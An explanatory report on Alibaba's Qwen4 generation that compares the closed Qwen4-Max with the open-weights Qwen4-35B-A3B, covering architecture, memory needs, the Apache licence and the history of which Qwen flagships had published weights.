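# Alibaba's open Qwen4-35B-A3B and closed Qwen4-Max

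## What Alibaba released and what it kept

Qwen is a family of AI models that the Chinese technology company Alibaba has developed since 2023. The models answer questions and write programs, and the newer generations take images and video as well as text. Alibaba has let the public download many of them, starting with a small model in August 2023. The fourth generation, Qwen4, came out in two parts at the end of 2026. Qwen4-Max is the strongest model in the family, and outsiders can use it only through Alibaba's services. Qwen4-35B-A3B is far smaller, and anyone may download it, alter it and build a business on it.

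### The sequence of releases

Alibaba began with a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026. Developers could access it through Alibaba's Token Plan subscription, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). Other users could try it in Alibaba's applications.

The general release followed on Monday 16 November. According to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026), the model became available to all customers of QwenCloud, Alibaba's cloud service for AI. Developers there use an API, a paid interface that lets their programs send requests to a model on Alibaba's machines. Alibaba did not publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let others run it themselves. Stan (2026) made the missing weights the main news in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without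 open weights*, with some reason, since Alibaba had published the weights of the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, only three months before.

In the closing paragraph of the same announcement, Alibaba described Max as only the first look at Qwen4 and said that smaller models from the same lineage and generation of training methods would follow as open source, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a long write-up on a Korean developers' forum. Alibaba gave no sizes or dates for these models. It did not mention the weights of Max, so it neither promised to release them later nor ruled it out. On 17 November, the forum's writer found no Qwen4 weights of any size on Hugging Face, the website where most developers download open models.

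The whole generation was closed for eighteen days. On 4 December, Alibaba put the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B online, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

Alibaba decided in November to withhold its flagship. On 4 December it released the open model, as it had already announced, and nobody lost access to anything. The order is easy to confuse, partly because TechNode's headlines used "opens" for both the November preview, which let subscribers use a service, and the December release, which gave the public the files.

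Alibaba had promised more than one smaller model, but on 6 December its Qwen4 collection on Hugging Face still held only one, in two numerical formats, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026). The Qwen team says more are coming, according to Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

### Reading the name "35B-A3B"

A language model splits text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of words, and converts them into numbers. It then multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of text until the model predicts well. The weights contain almost everything the model has learned, so anyone who has them and the software to run them has a working model.

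The "35B" in Qwen4-35B-A3B means that the model has about 35 billion of these numbers, and "A3B" means that about 3 billion of them are active, or used to process any one token.

The gap between the two figures comes from a design called mixture of experts. At many points in the calculation the model has a large set of alternative sub-networks, the experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for the token at hand. Faisal gives the numbers for this model: the router picks 8 experts out of 256, and one further expert runs every time. The next token may go to a different eight. (Eight in 256 is about 3%, while 3 billion in 35 billion is nearer 9%. The difference arises because other parts of the network, the shared expert among them, work on every token.)

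A dense model has no router and uses all its weights for every token. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.8-27B is dense, so its name gives only one parameter count. It has fewer total weights than the new model but does roughly nine times as much multiplying per token. The active count is therefore a rough guide to speed and running cost. The total count is a guide to memory, because the router may select any expert for any token, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory.

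Qwen's Hugging Face page lists Qwen4-35B-A3B at 57 billion parameters rather than the 35 billion in its name, and the larger figure is the relevant one for buying hardware. According to PyTorchKR, the extra 22 billion consist of a 20-billion-parameter lookup table for short runs of tokens (the "n-gram embeddings") and a 2-billion-parameter module that predicts several tokens ahead. Hugging Face also puts the active parameters at about 3.8 billion, compared with 3 billion in the name and on Alibaba's model card.

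### Fitting the model into a computer

In the standard format each weight takes 16 bits, or two bytes, so 57 billion weights need about 114 billion bytes. This matches the 106 GiB that PyTorchKR gives for the full download (a GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes). No consumer graphics card has that much memory. Quantization makes the model smaller by storing weights with fewer bits, which lowers quality somewhat. An 8-bit version takes 56 GiB and a 4-bit version 44 GiB. The 4-bit version is more than half the size of the 8-bit one, presumably because parts of it are still stored with more bits.

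Unsloth, a company that prepares compressed copies of open models, had its versions ready almost at once. Its 4-bit copy takes up 32 GB and its 3-bit copy runs on a machine with 18 GB of memory, according to *Bemutatkozott az Alibaba Qwen4-35B-A3B AI modellje* (2026), a report by the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. The software can reduce the memory needed by leaving the lookup table on the computer's solid-state drive. VentureBeat described 4-bit compression as nearly lossless for the older Qwen3.5 models, but that is no evidence of how much quality is lost at three bits or in Qwen4. Benchmark scores from the 16-bit files may therefore not apply to the copy that fits on a laptop.

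The same caution applies to the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the prompt, any attached documents and the answer so far. Qwen4-35B-A3B has a maximum of 1,048,576 tokens, enough for several long novels. But a model also stores data about the text it has already read, and this cache takes up memory alongside the weights. PyTorchKR describes one recipe for running a 4-bit version on an RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card with 32 GB of its own memory. The recipe moves the lookup table into about 25 GiB of the computer's ordinary memory, and even so it limits the cache to 32,768 tokens, one thirty-second of the advertised window. The model can therefore run on a single home graphics card, but not with a million-token context on that card using that recipe.

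### Open weights, open source and the Apache licence

"Open weights" is a more exact term for the December release than "open source", which Alibaba and most of the press use. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code it was built from, so people can study and rebuild it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training code and the training data, or at least a thorough account of the data. Alibaba has generally published neither for Qwen. A person who downloads Qwen4-35B-A3B can run and change it but cannot reproduce it from scratch or check what text it was trained on.

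A smaller omission is the "base" model, the version before Alibaba trains it to follow instructions. The Qwen4 collection had none when PyTorchKR saw it on 6 December. Alibaba had released one with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which VentureBeat presented as a service to researchers.

The weights come under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence from 2004. Developers, research institutions and companies anywhere may download, deploy and commercially use the model for free, according to 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*, a Chinese news brief drawn from Alibaba's announcement. They may also modify the weights and share or sell the result without publishing their changes, but they have to include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence covers any of the contributors' patents that the work itself would infringe, though users lose that patent licence if they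 sue someone for patent infringement over the work. It includes no warranty and no right to Alibaba's trademarks.

Perhaps the most important term is that the grant is irrevocable. Even if Alibaba deleted the page, every existing copy would remain lawful to use and share. Unsloth, an outside company, compressed the files and republished them under the same terms as *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF*. Some Qwen downloads have more restrictive terms. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the weights of Qwen3.8-Max came under a custom licence.

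### What an API customer goes without

Customers of Qwen4-Max send text, images or video to Alibaba's machines and get text back. This is enough for many purposes, and customers don't need their own hardware to run the model. But it rules out several things that the open model allows.

Customers cannot inspect Qwen4-Max or run it offline. Researchers often trace the numbers a model computes as it runs to learn why it gave an answer, but with Qwen4-Max they can see only the answers. Every prompt goes to a server that Alibaba controls, which may be unacceptable for medical records or company secrets, and customers cannot use the model when their connection or the service is down.

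Users of Qwen4-Max also cannot keep an old version. Alibaba hosts the model, decides when to retire it, and can update it without changing its name. A firm that has spent months testing one version of Qwen4-35B-A3B can store the files and use exactly that version for ten years.

A closed model's customers cannot retrain it independently. Some hosts sell a limited form of retraining as a service, but on their own machines and terms. With open weights anyone can try, though they may not succeed. *Welcome Qwen 4*, Hugging Face's post on the launch (merve and Yakefu, 2026), describes using two data-centre graphics processors to train a small add-on to Qwen4-35B-A3B for sorting security alerts. PyTorchKR relays the results. On twelve test tasks kept out of the training, the original model passed four, and the modified model passed six after 50 rounds of adjustment and three after 100. With only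 twelve tasks these differences could easily be luck, and the post advises choosing among versions by separate tests. Hugging Face had worked with the Qwen team to have the model running in several tools on launch day, so the people who did this were not complete outsiders. But the licence lets anyone who has the files try the same thing without asking Alibaba.

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B and also sells API access to the model. The API comes with what the model card calls "more production features", such as built-in tools, as quoted in らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 MoEで高速推論* (2026). Only users of this smaller model, not of the flagship Qwen4-Max, can choose between open weights and the paid API.

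### The two models side by side

The parameter counts below come from PyTorchKR's two write-ups, which draw on Alibaba's launch post and model card.

| | Qwen4-Max | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| General release | 16 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion in the lookup table | 35 billion, plus 20 billion in the lookup table and 2 billion for predicting ahead |
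| Active parameters | 71 billion | 3 billion (about 3.8 billion by Hugging Face's count) |
| Inputs | Text, images, video | Text, images, video |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Access | Alibaba's API, subscription and apps | Download; also Alibaba's API |
| Licence for the weights | None | Apache 2.0 |

Qwen4-Max has nearly seventy times as many total parameters as Qwen4-35B-A3B and about 24 times as many active parameters (19 times by Hugging Face's count). Its 2.4 trillion main parameters alone would fill 4.8 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so hardly anyone could have run the model at home even if Alibaba had published them. Withholding them in November mostly affected rival cloud companies, large firms and some university groups, which had a data centre or the money to rent one.

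Both models accept video and about a million tokens, but these matching rows describe only what a user can put in. A model can accept a thousand-page file and still miss a relevant sentence in it.

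## What the published designs show about the two models

Alibaba has described Qwen4-Max's design only in outline, and most of the fine detail about the Qwen4 architecture comes from a third model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Alibaba released that model with open weights in August 2026 as a preview of the architecture it planned to use for Qwen4, according to The Next Web's *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026).

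LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) gives the fullest account of that preview. It was written by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. They had to get every part of the design working, with help from Qwen's engineers, so they give exact sizes and formulas. Alibaba's launch post for Max has only a diagram and short descriptions, so the sizes in the next four subsections are the preview's, and the two Qwen4 models may use different ones.

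### Three layers that compress the past

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers. The vector then passes through 48 layers, and each layer changes it a little. Each layer has two parts: the first brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second, the mixture of experts, works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

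The layers come in groups of four. In the first three of each group, the part that deals with earlier tokens is a Gated DeltaNet, a method that Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh introduced in 2024. It summarises everything the model has read so far in a grid of numbers called the state. (Each layer really has several such grids side by side, which all work in the same way.) For every new token, the layer calculates a key k, which is the label to store something under, a value v, which is the thing to store, and a query q, which is the label to look up. It then updates the state:

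Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Sₜ₋₁ is the state before token number t, and Sₜ is the state after it. I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The small ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a grid, so kₜkₜᵀ and vₜkₜᵀ are grids. The layer calculates two numbers between 0 and 1 from the token. The first, αₜ, sets how much of the old state survives, and the second, βₜ, sets how strongly the new token is written in. The layer's output is Sₜqₜ, which is what the state now holds under the label qₜ.

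The formula is easier to read after some rearranging:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The bracket is the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key, so the layer writes only a correction. Suppose α is 1, the key has length 1, the state returns 10 for this key, and the new value is 20. If β is 0.5, the state returns 15 afterwards. If β is 1, it returns 20 and the old value is gone. Plain linear attention, an older method, adds the new value to the old one and would return 30. The correction is the "delta" in the name. The "gate" is α, which lets the layer clear old material, for example when a new document begins.

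The state is the same size after a million tokens as after ten, so the memory and compute needed for each new token don't grow with the length of the text. But a state of fixed size can't hold a million tokens word for word, and by page 600 it may no longer contain a phone number from page 3.

### One layer that goes back to the text

The fourth layer in each group can still find the phone number. It uses Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA), a less computationally intensive version of the attention in most language models. Ordinary attention stores the key and value of every earlier token and overwrites none of them. For each new token, it compares the token's query with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The computation therefore grows with the length of the text.

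QSA stores the same keys and values and reads only a few of them. A small component called the indexer chooses which. It has its own shorter keys of 128 numbers, and it averages them over every four consecutive tokens, so that each block of four has a single index key. For the new token it makes four short queries and scores every block:

s = (1/√128) · [max(0, q₁·k) + max(0, q₂·k) + max(0, q₃·k) + max(0, q₄·k)]

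The q's are the four queries and k is the block's index key. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives a large number when the lists resemble each other. Each negative result counts as zero, so a bad match for one query cannot cancel a good match for another. Dividing by √128 keeps the scores in a reasonable range.

The layer selects the 512 highest-scoring blocks, which contain 2,048 tokens. If the newest block is still incomplete, the layer also reads up to three tokens from it, for a maximum of 2,051. It then applies ordinary attention to these tokens, using their full keys and values. LMSYS stresses that the averaged keys serve only as an index.

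In a text of a million tokens, 2,051 is about 0.2%. The indexer chooses again for every new token, so a passage it misses once may be selected later. But it could still fail on a question that depends on five thousand scattered ledger entries, because they won't fit into any single selection. It may also miss a rare word if the index averages that word's key with those of three common neighbours. Tests on long documents are needed to find out how often these failures happen in practice.

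### A table of short phrases

At the second layer, the model also looks up the last few tokens in a very large table. This is called an "n-gram embedding" because a run of n tokens is an n-gram. For example, when the model reads "City" after "New York", the table can supply information about the whole phrase before attention has computed it.

The table cannot have a row for every phrase. Qwen's model card for the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lists a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, which allows more than 60 billion pairs and far more triples. The preview instead uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns any pair or triple into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row, but the model applies eight different hashes to the last two tokens and eight to the last three, so two phrases that share a row under one hash will usually get different rows under the others. The 16 rows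 contain 160 numbers each and together form a vector of 2,560, the same length as the token's own. A gate compares this vector with what the model has already calculated and scales it before adding it in, so that a useless entry does little harm.

Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, compares the table to a cache that saves the results of repeated calculations. This is a little misleading, because the model learns the table in training, like its other weights, and nothing a user types changes it. But the comparison does convey that looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, however many rows there are. The drawback, as Guyot (2026) points out in *Qwen4-Max*, is the storage the table needs.

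### Four residual paths and a drafting module

In most language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received. The running total is called the residual stream, and it lets a late layer use what an early layer computed without every layer in between having to reproduce it. It also helps training, because corrections can reach the early layers by the same route.

Qwen4 has four of these streams in parallel. Before each part of a layer, a set of gates blends the four into one vector, number by number. Afterwards, the model calculates four coefficients that set how much of that part's output goes back into each stream. One stream could in principle carry information almost intact from the third layer to the fortieth while the others change. Alibaba says it uses this "gated residual" to improve information flow between layers and make training more stable.

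The last component, the multi-token prediction module, speeds up text generation. A language model normally needs a full pass through all its layers for each token it produces. The module, a single extra layer in the preview, predicts several tokens ahead. The main model then checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first that fails. LMSYS got an average of 3.3 tokens from each round of predicting and checking on four Nvidia B200 processors. Checking several tokens at once is faster than producing them one by one because the hardware spends much of its time fetching weights from memory and can use each fetched weight for more than one token. The speedup is smaller in a mixture of experts, where the tokens may need different experts.

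### Which parts are in which model

PyTorchKR's summary of the launch post confirms this design in outline for Qwen4-Max: the three-to-one pattern of layers, the indexer that selects small blocks, the four residual branches, the n-gram lookup at the second layer and the prediction module. *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026) describes all of these except the prediction module. Neither account gives the budget of 512 blocks or the number of hashes, so those figures may differ in Max.

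The evidence for Qwen4-35B-A3B is more uneven. The n-gram table and the prediction module are certainly present, because they account for 22 billion of the parameters in the download. The model card, as quoted by らぼまる, describes "a hybrid of linear attention and sparse attention" but doesn't name the methods in that passage. *Qwen 4 (Qwen4-35B-A3B)* (Aleinikov, 2026) identifies them as Gated DeltaNet and QSA, and places the table at the second layer, as in Max. An AI-written summary of the launch post by merve and Yakefu also names Gated DeltaNet and gives a limit of 2,048 tokens for the sparse attention, which would match the preview's 512 blocks of four. This is weak evidence for the exact limit, but there is little doubt about the overall design.

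The small model very likely has the three-to-one pattern too, since the earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B already had it. The gated residual is the least certain part. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the small model, says it has several of the Qwen4 innovations and describes the attention, the table and the experts, but not the residual paths. The downloadable files would show whether the model has the gates, because gates have their own weights, which would be listed there.

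The two models clearly differ in their proportions:

| | Qwen4-Max | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main parameters | 2.4 trillion | 125 billion | 35 billion |
| Active for each token | 71 billion (3%) | 6 billion (5%) | 3 billion (9%), or 3.8 billion (11%) |
| N-gram table | 328 billion | 51 billion | 20 billion |
| Table relative to main parameters | 14% | 41% | 57% |

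The small model differs from Max in its proportions as well as its size. It uses a much larger share of its weights for each token, and it has a much larger table for its size. A plausible reason for this design is that home computers have little fast memory but plenty of disk space, and the table is the only large part of the model that can stay on disk while the model runs.

### The cost of a million tokens

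A long context requires memory to store keys and values, and computation to compare each token with the earlier ones. Each of Qwen4's two kinds of attention layer helps with a different one of these requirements.

The older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has the same headline size as the new model, illustrates how much memory attention needs. According to Qwen's model card, 30 of its 40 layers use Gated DeltaNet and 10 use ordinary attention. For every token, each attention layer stores two keys and two values of 256 numbers each, which take 2,048 bytes at 16 bits per number. The ten attention layers therefore need 20,480 bytes per token, or 20 GiB for a full window of 1,048,576 tokens. If all 40 layers used ordinary attention, they would need 80 GiB, which is more than a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory can hold, even without the model's weights. The Gated DeltaNet layers also need memory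 for their states, but that amount doesn't grow with the length of the text.

If Qwen4-35B-A3B has kept these dimensions, its cache also comes to about 20 GiB. At the preview's size, one key of 128 numbers for every four tokens takes 64 bytes per token in each layer, so the index keys add only about 0.6 GiB for ten layers and the full window.

Sparse attention contributes nothing to this saving. It reads only a small part of the stored keys and values for each token, but it has to keep them all because the next token may need different ones. LMSYS attributes the memory saving to having a growing cache in only 12 of the 48 layers. Reports that credit the smaller cache to linear and sparse attention together, as 智东西 does, are therefore imprecise. PyTorchKR found the same three-to-one ratio in the model card of Qwen3.8-Max, with ordinary attention instead of sparse attention in every fourth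 layer. So Qwen models already had the fourfold reduction in memory, and Qwen4 added a reduction in computation.

To read a prompt of a million tokens, an ordinary attention layer compares every token with all the tokens before it, which makes about 550 billion pairs. With the preview's settings, a QSA layer fully compares each token with at most 2,051 tokens, or about 2 billion pairs in total. Its indexer still scores every block, which adds about 137 billion comparisons, though these use much shorter vectors and only one key for every four tokens. The work per token therefore still grows with the length of the text, but far more slowly. Beyond a few thousand tokens, according to LMSYS, the indexer takes more work than the attention step that follows it. To reduce this work, LMSYS's software runs the drafting module's indexer only once per round, on the tokens that the main model has just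 accepted, and reuses that selection for the guesses that follow.

We can't do the same calculation for Qwen4-Max. The memory it needs for a million tokens depends on the number of layers and the size of the keys, and the launch post's outline of the design isn't detailed enough to determine either.

### Fitting 57 billion parameters into 18 GB

Memory for the weights is simple arithmetic. A billion parameters take 2 GB at 16 bits each, 0.5 GB at 4 bits and 0.375 GB at 3 bits. For the small model this gives:

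| Part | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | 13.1 GB |
| Prediction module, 2 billion | 4 GB | 1 GB | 0.8 GB |
| N-gram table, 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 7.5 GB |
| Everything, 57 billion | 114 GB | 28.5 GB | 21.4 GB |
| Everything except the table | 74 GB | 18.5 GB | 13.9 GB |

Even at 3 bits, the model fits on a machine with 18 GB of memory only if the table stays on the disk.

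The table can stay there because the model reads very little of it for each token. With the preview's settings, a token needs 16 rows of 160 numbers, about 5 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, out of a table of some 95 GiB. Which rows it needs depends only on the last three tokens, so the computer can start fetching them as soon as the token is known, and it has until the second layer to finish.

LMSYS tested this on a server with four H200 processors by moving the preview's table from the processors' own memory to the computer's ordinary memory. This freed 23 GiB on each processor and increased the server's cache capacity from 1.84 million tokens to 3.28 million. Speed changed by no more than a tenth of a percent with one, two or four users at a time, and four test prompts produced exactly the same tokens as before. A disk is slower than ordinary memory, so the result doesn't apply directly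 to a laptop, but 5 kilobytes per token is a small load for a disk too.

The 35 billion main parameters, by contrast, belong in memory, because reading the experts from disk would be too slow. Even at 4 bits, the 3 billion active parameters take up 1.5 GB for each token. A fast solid-state drive reads perhaps 7 GB per second, so a model that fetched all of these parameters from disk would manage fewer than five tokens per second. The computer also can't fetch the experts far in advance, because each router chooses its experts based on the results of earlier layers.

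Unsloth built its compressed versions around this difference. Each comes as two files, one with the main model and the prediction module and the other with only the table. The program can leave the second file on disk and read single rows from it. With the table on disk, the 3-bit versions need 17.2 to 19.4 GB of memory and the 4-bit versions 20.5 to 24.7 GB. This is more than the 13.9 and 18.5 GB listed above, presumably because some weights again keep more bits. A 3-bit version also needs 20 GB of disk space, according to 智东西.

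So 18 GB can be enough, but only just. Unsloth's sizes cover only the weights. The cache, the working space for calculations and the component that processes images need additional memory, and Unsloth recommends an 18 GB machine only for short contexts. Leaving out the prediction module saves another 0.5 to 1.7 GB but makes the model slower. If the 20 GiB estimate is right, the cache for the full million-token window would alone exceed the machine's memory.

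### What the small model reveals about Qwen4-Max

Outsiders can check Alibaba's statements about the small model's design by counting its parameters and looking at how its layers are arranged. They could also switch off the n-gram table and measure how much worse the predictions get, or raise the indexer's budget from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and see whether the model finds more in a long document.

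After Max launched, PyTorchKR's writer noticed that its gated residual resembled hyper-connections, an existing method for widening the residual stream, and that its n-gram table resembled Engram, a design from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The writer could not tell whether the methods were the same, because Alibaba had cited neither and had published no detailed formulas. The August preview gives most of the answer for the residual streams. LMSYS, who wrote their account with Qwen's engineers, say that the design follows hyper-connections and adds gates from another method. Max probably does something similar, since it has the same four branches under the same name.

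The small model's design is weaker evidence of how well Max's parts work than of which parts Max has. If the small model's indexer often misses relevant passages, Max may not have the same problem, since it is far larger and may have a larger budget. If the table matters a great deal in the small model, it may matter less in Max, where it is a much smaller part of the model. 杨 reports that Alibaba says it tailors the smaller Qwen4 models to the tasks that small models are better at, so a strength or weakness of the small model could come from those choices rather than from the architecture.

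Training is the largest unknown. Alibaba reports that Max's error never jumped suddenly during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and credits this mostly to the new architecture and better optimisation. It published the error curve, but the horizontal axis shows only the percentage of training completed, so the curve doesn't show how many tokens Alibaba used, as PyTorchKR points out.

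Alibaba's best evidence for the design is a comparison of the base versions of Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, which both have 2.4 trillion main parameters. It tested how well they predict text about general knowledge, code, question answering and science, measured in bits per byte. This is the average amount of information needed to correct the model's prediction for each byte of text, so lower is better. By Alibaba's figures, the new model scored about 5 to 13% lower in all four areas, with a quarter fewer active parameters. Here too, nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much of the gain comes from the architecture, because the two models may also have had different training data, or different amounts of it. The small model's weights don't help, because they contain no record of its training text.

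Alibaba says its smaller models share a lineage and training methods with Max. This could mean that Max produced some of the small model's training material, a common practice called distillation, or only that the same team trained both in similar ways. The small model's weights might contain hints, such as shared quirks of wording, but to investigate them properly a researcher would want the probabilities Max assigns to each token, which a description of its architecture doesn't include.

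## Which earlier Qwen flagships had open weights

Alibaba kept most of its earlier Qwen flagships closed. It has shown seven models named Max since January 2025 and published the weights of only one, Qwen3.8-Max. The summary of Stan's article on the launch of Qwen4-Max, "Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, its weights stay closed", would mislead readers into thinking that Alibaba used to publish its best models and has now stopped.

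The summary has some basis, because "flagship" hasn't always meant Max. Alibaba began both the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 generations with a large open model and released a closed Max later, so until then anyone could download the best model of the generation.

### The record since January 2025

Qwen keeps a dated log of its open releases on GitHub. The table below combines this log with Alibaba's announcements and press reports. The wait is the time from a model's launch to the release of its weights.

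| Launch | Top model | Weights published? | Wait | Licence | Smaller open models of the same generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | No | – | – | Qwen2.5-72B and below, since September 2024 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | None | Apache 2.0 | Qwen3-30B-A3B and six dense models |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | No | – | – | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B |
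| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Yes | None | Apache 2.0 | Seven models from 0.8 to 122 billion parameters, by 2 March |
| March 2026 | Qwen3.5-Max-Preview | No | – | – | The Qwen3.5 models above |
| Early April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | No | – | – | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (16 April), Qwen3.6-27B (22 April) |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | No | – | – | The Qwen3.6 models above |
| 20 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | No | – | – | None in Qwen's log |
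| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Yes, with fewer features | 9 days | Qwen3.8-Max License | Qwen3.8-27B (14 August), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (26 August) |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Not by 6 December | – | – | Qwen4-35B-A3B (4 December) |

The closed Max models go back further than this table. In 2024, Qwen introduced Qwen-Max-0428, which was larger than its open models, then up to 110 billion parameters. It offered the model only through a demo and an API. Qwen-Max-0428 was barely better than the largest open model. On MT-Bench, where another AI model grades answers out of ten, it scored 8.96 against 8.88. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, it had 1,186 points against 1,172, which means it would win about 52% of comparisons. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, traces the division between open and closed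 models to the first Qwen generation, which had a large open model, Qwen-72B, and a separate large closed one.

Alibaba Group called Qwen2.5-Max "proprietary" in *Alibaba Cloud’s Qwen2.5-Max Secures Top Rankings in Chatbot Arena* (2025). Qwen offered the model through the API and the Qwen Chat website.

Three months later Alibaba released Qwen3, the release that best supports the common account. *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*, a news roundup from the time, reported that all the Qwen3 models, including the 235-billion-parameter flagship, were available at once under Apache 2.0. But in September Alibaba added Qwen3-Max, which has over a trillion parameters. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, called it "our largest and most capable model to date" and offered it only through chat and API.

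The public may not have missed much by not getting Qwen3-Max's weights. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reported that the model scored just below the smaller, open Qwen3-235B-A22B on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests and is published by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Alibaba was still training the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max at that point, which might explain why the larger model scored lower.

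The Qwen3.5 generation also began with an open model, which had 397 billion parameters. A closed Max appeared on a public leaderboard the following month, according to *Qwen Max*, an unofficial guide to the models at qwen-ai.pages.dev.

### What changed in the spring of 2026

In April, Jordamøn (2026) reported in the newsletter AI Central that Alibaba had released three closed models within three days. They included Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni, which works with speech as well as text and images. Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, had been open. Alibaba Cloud then offered a preview of Qwen3.6-Max through its API and the Qwen Studio website. The largest downloadable Qwen3.6 model had 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the open Qwen3.5 model released in February.

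Judging by Qwen's log, the whole next generation was closed. Alibaba presented Qwen3.7-Max at its cloud summit on 20 May, according to the model tracker labindex, and three months later the log still listed no Qwen3.7 weights of any size. Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the models missing from the log, has 397 billion parameters with 17 billion active, according to The Next Web. The model that Alibaba released openly in February has the same parameter counts, so Alibaba wasn't simply withholding every model above a certain size.

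*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described this as a shift from open to closed models, which is a fair description of the spring. Jordamøn dates the pattern to Qwen3-Max in September 2025, but Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen-Max-0428 were already closed. The Max models had never been open. In 2026, the largest open model that Alibaba published alongside them shrank from 397 billion parameters to 35 billion, and then Alibaba published none.

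### How Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in mid-July, when subscribers could use it at a tenth of the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*. Alibaba fully launched the model on Monday 3 August, China time (2 August in the United States). That day, the company announced that it would publish the weights the following week and that no Max model had been open before, according to 于 (2026) in *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*.

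Qwen kept the promise and, according to its own log, put the files on Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart, on Wednesday 12 August. This was nine days after the launch, slightly longer than the "within a week" stated in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. 华尔街见闻 gives the release date as 13 August.

Releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max was much more generous than releasing any of the small models. According to the same article, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index, 11 points above Qwen3.7-Max. It placed fifth among all models and second among the open ones, behind Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. The software developer Simon Willison called the decision "a reversal" of the one in May not to release Qwen3.7-Max. It was also a break from Alibaba's longer practice, since the company had not released the weights of any earlier Max.

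Running the model with 8 or 16 bits per weight takes at least two servers full of Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X processors, according to 华尔街见闻, while 4-bit versions made by the company Inferact fit on one server. Most people who benefit from such a release therefore do so indirectly, through competing hosts that offer the model at different prices or with different privacy terms.

### What the download left out

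The files have a name of their own, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and they aren't quite the model that Alibaba sells. In the model card, Qwen describes the hosted Qwen3.8-Max as a version "based on" the open one with additional features:

| | Open Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text | Text, images, video |
| Reasoning before each answer | Always on | Can be turned off |
| Context window | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 | 1 million tokens by default |
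| Built-in tools | No | Yes |

The missing image input probably matters most. Alibaba had trained the model to check its own work visually, for example by viewing a web page it had just written. Someone with only the downloaded files cannot use that skill directly. They could have a second model describe the page, but the description may leave out the layout misalignment that needs fixing.

The open model always reasons before answering, which makes it slower and more expensive for simple requests. A company sorting a million short customer messages into categories, for example, has to pay for reasoning on each one. Users can choose between three levels of effort, but even the lowest produces some reasoning.

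The open model handles 262,144 tokens by default, and users can extend it to about a million, so some reports overstate slightly when they say it also lacks the million-token context. Qwen's longest listed retrieval test for the model uses 256,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well the model works at a million.

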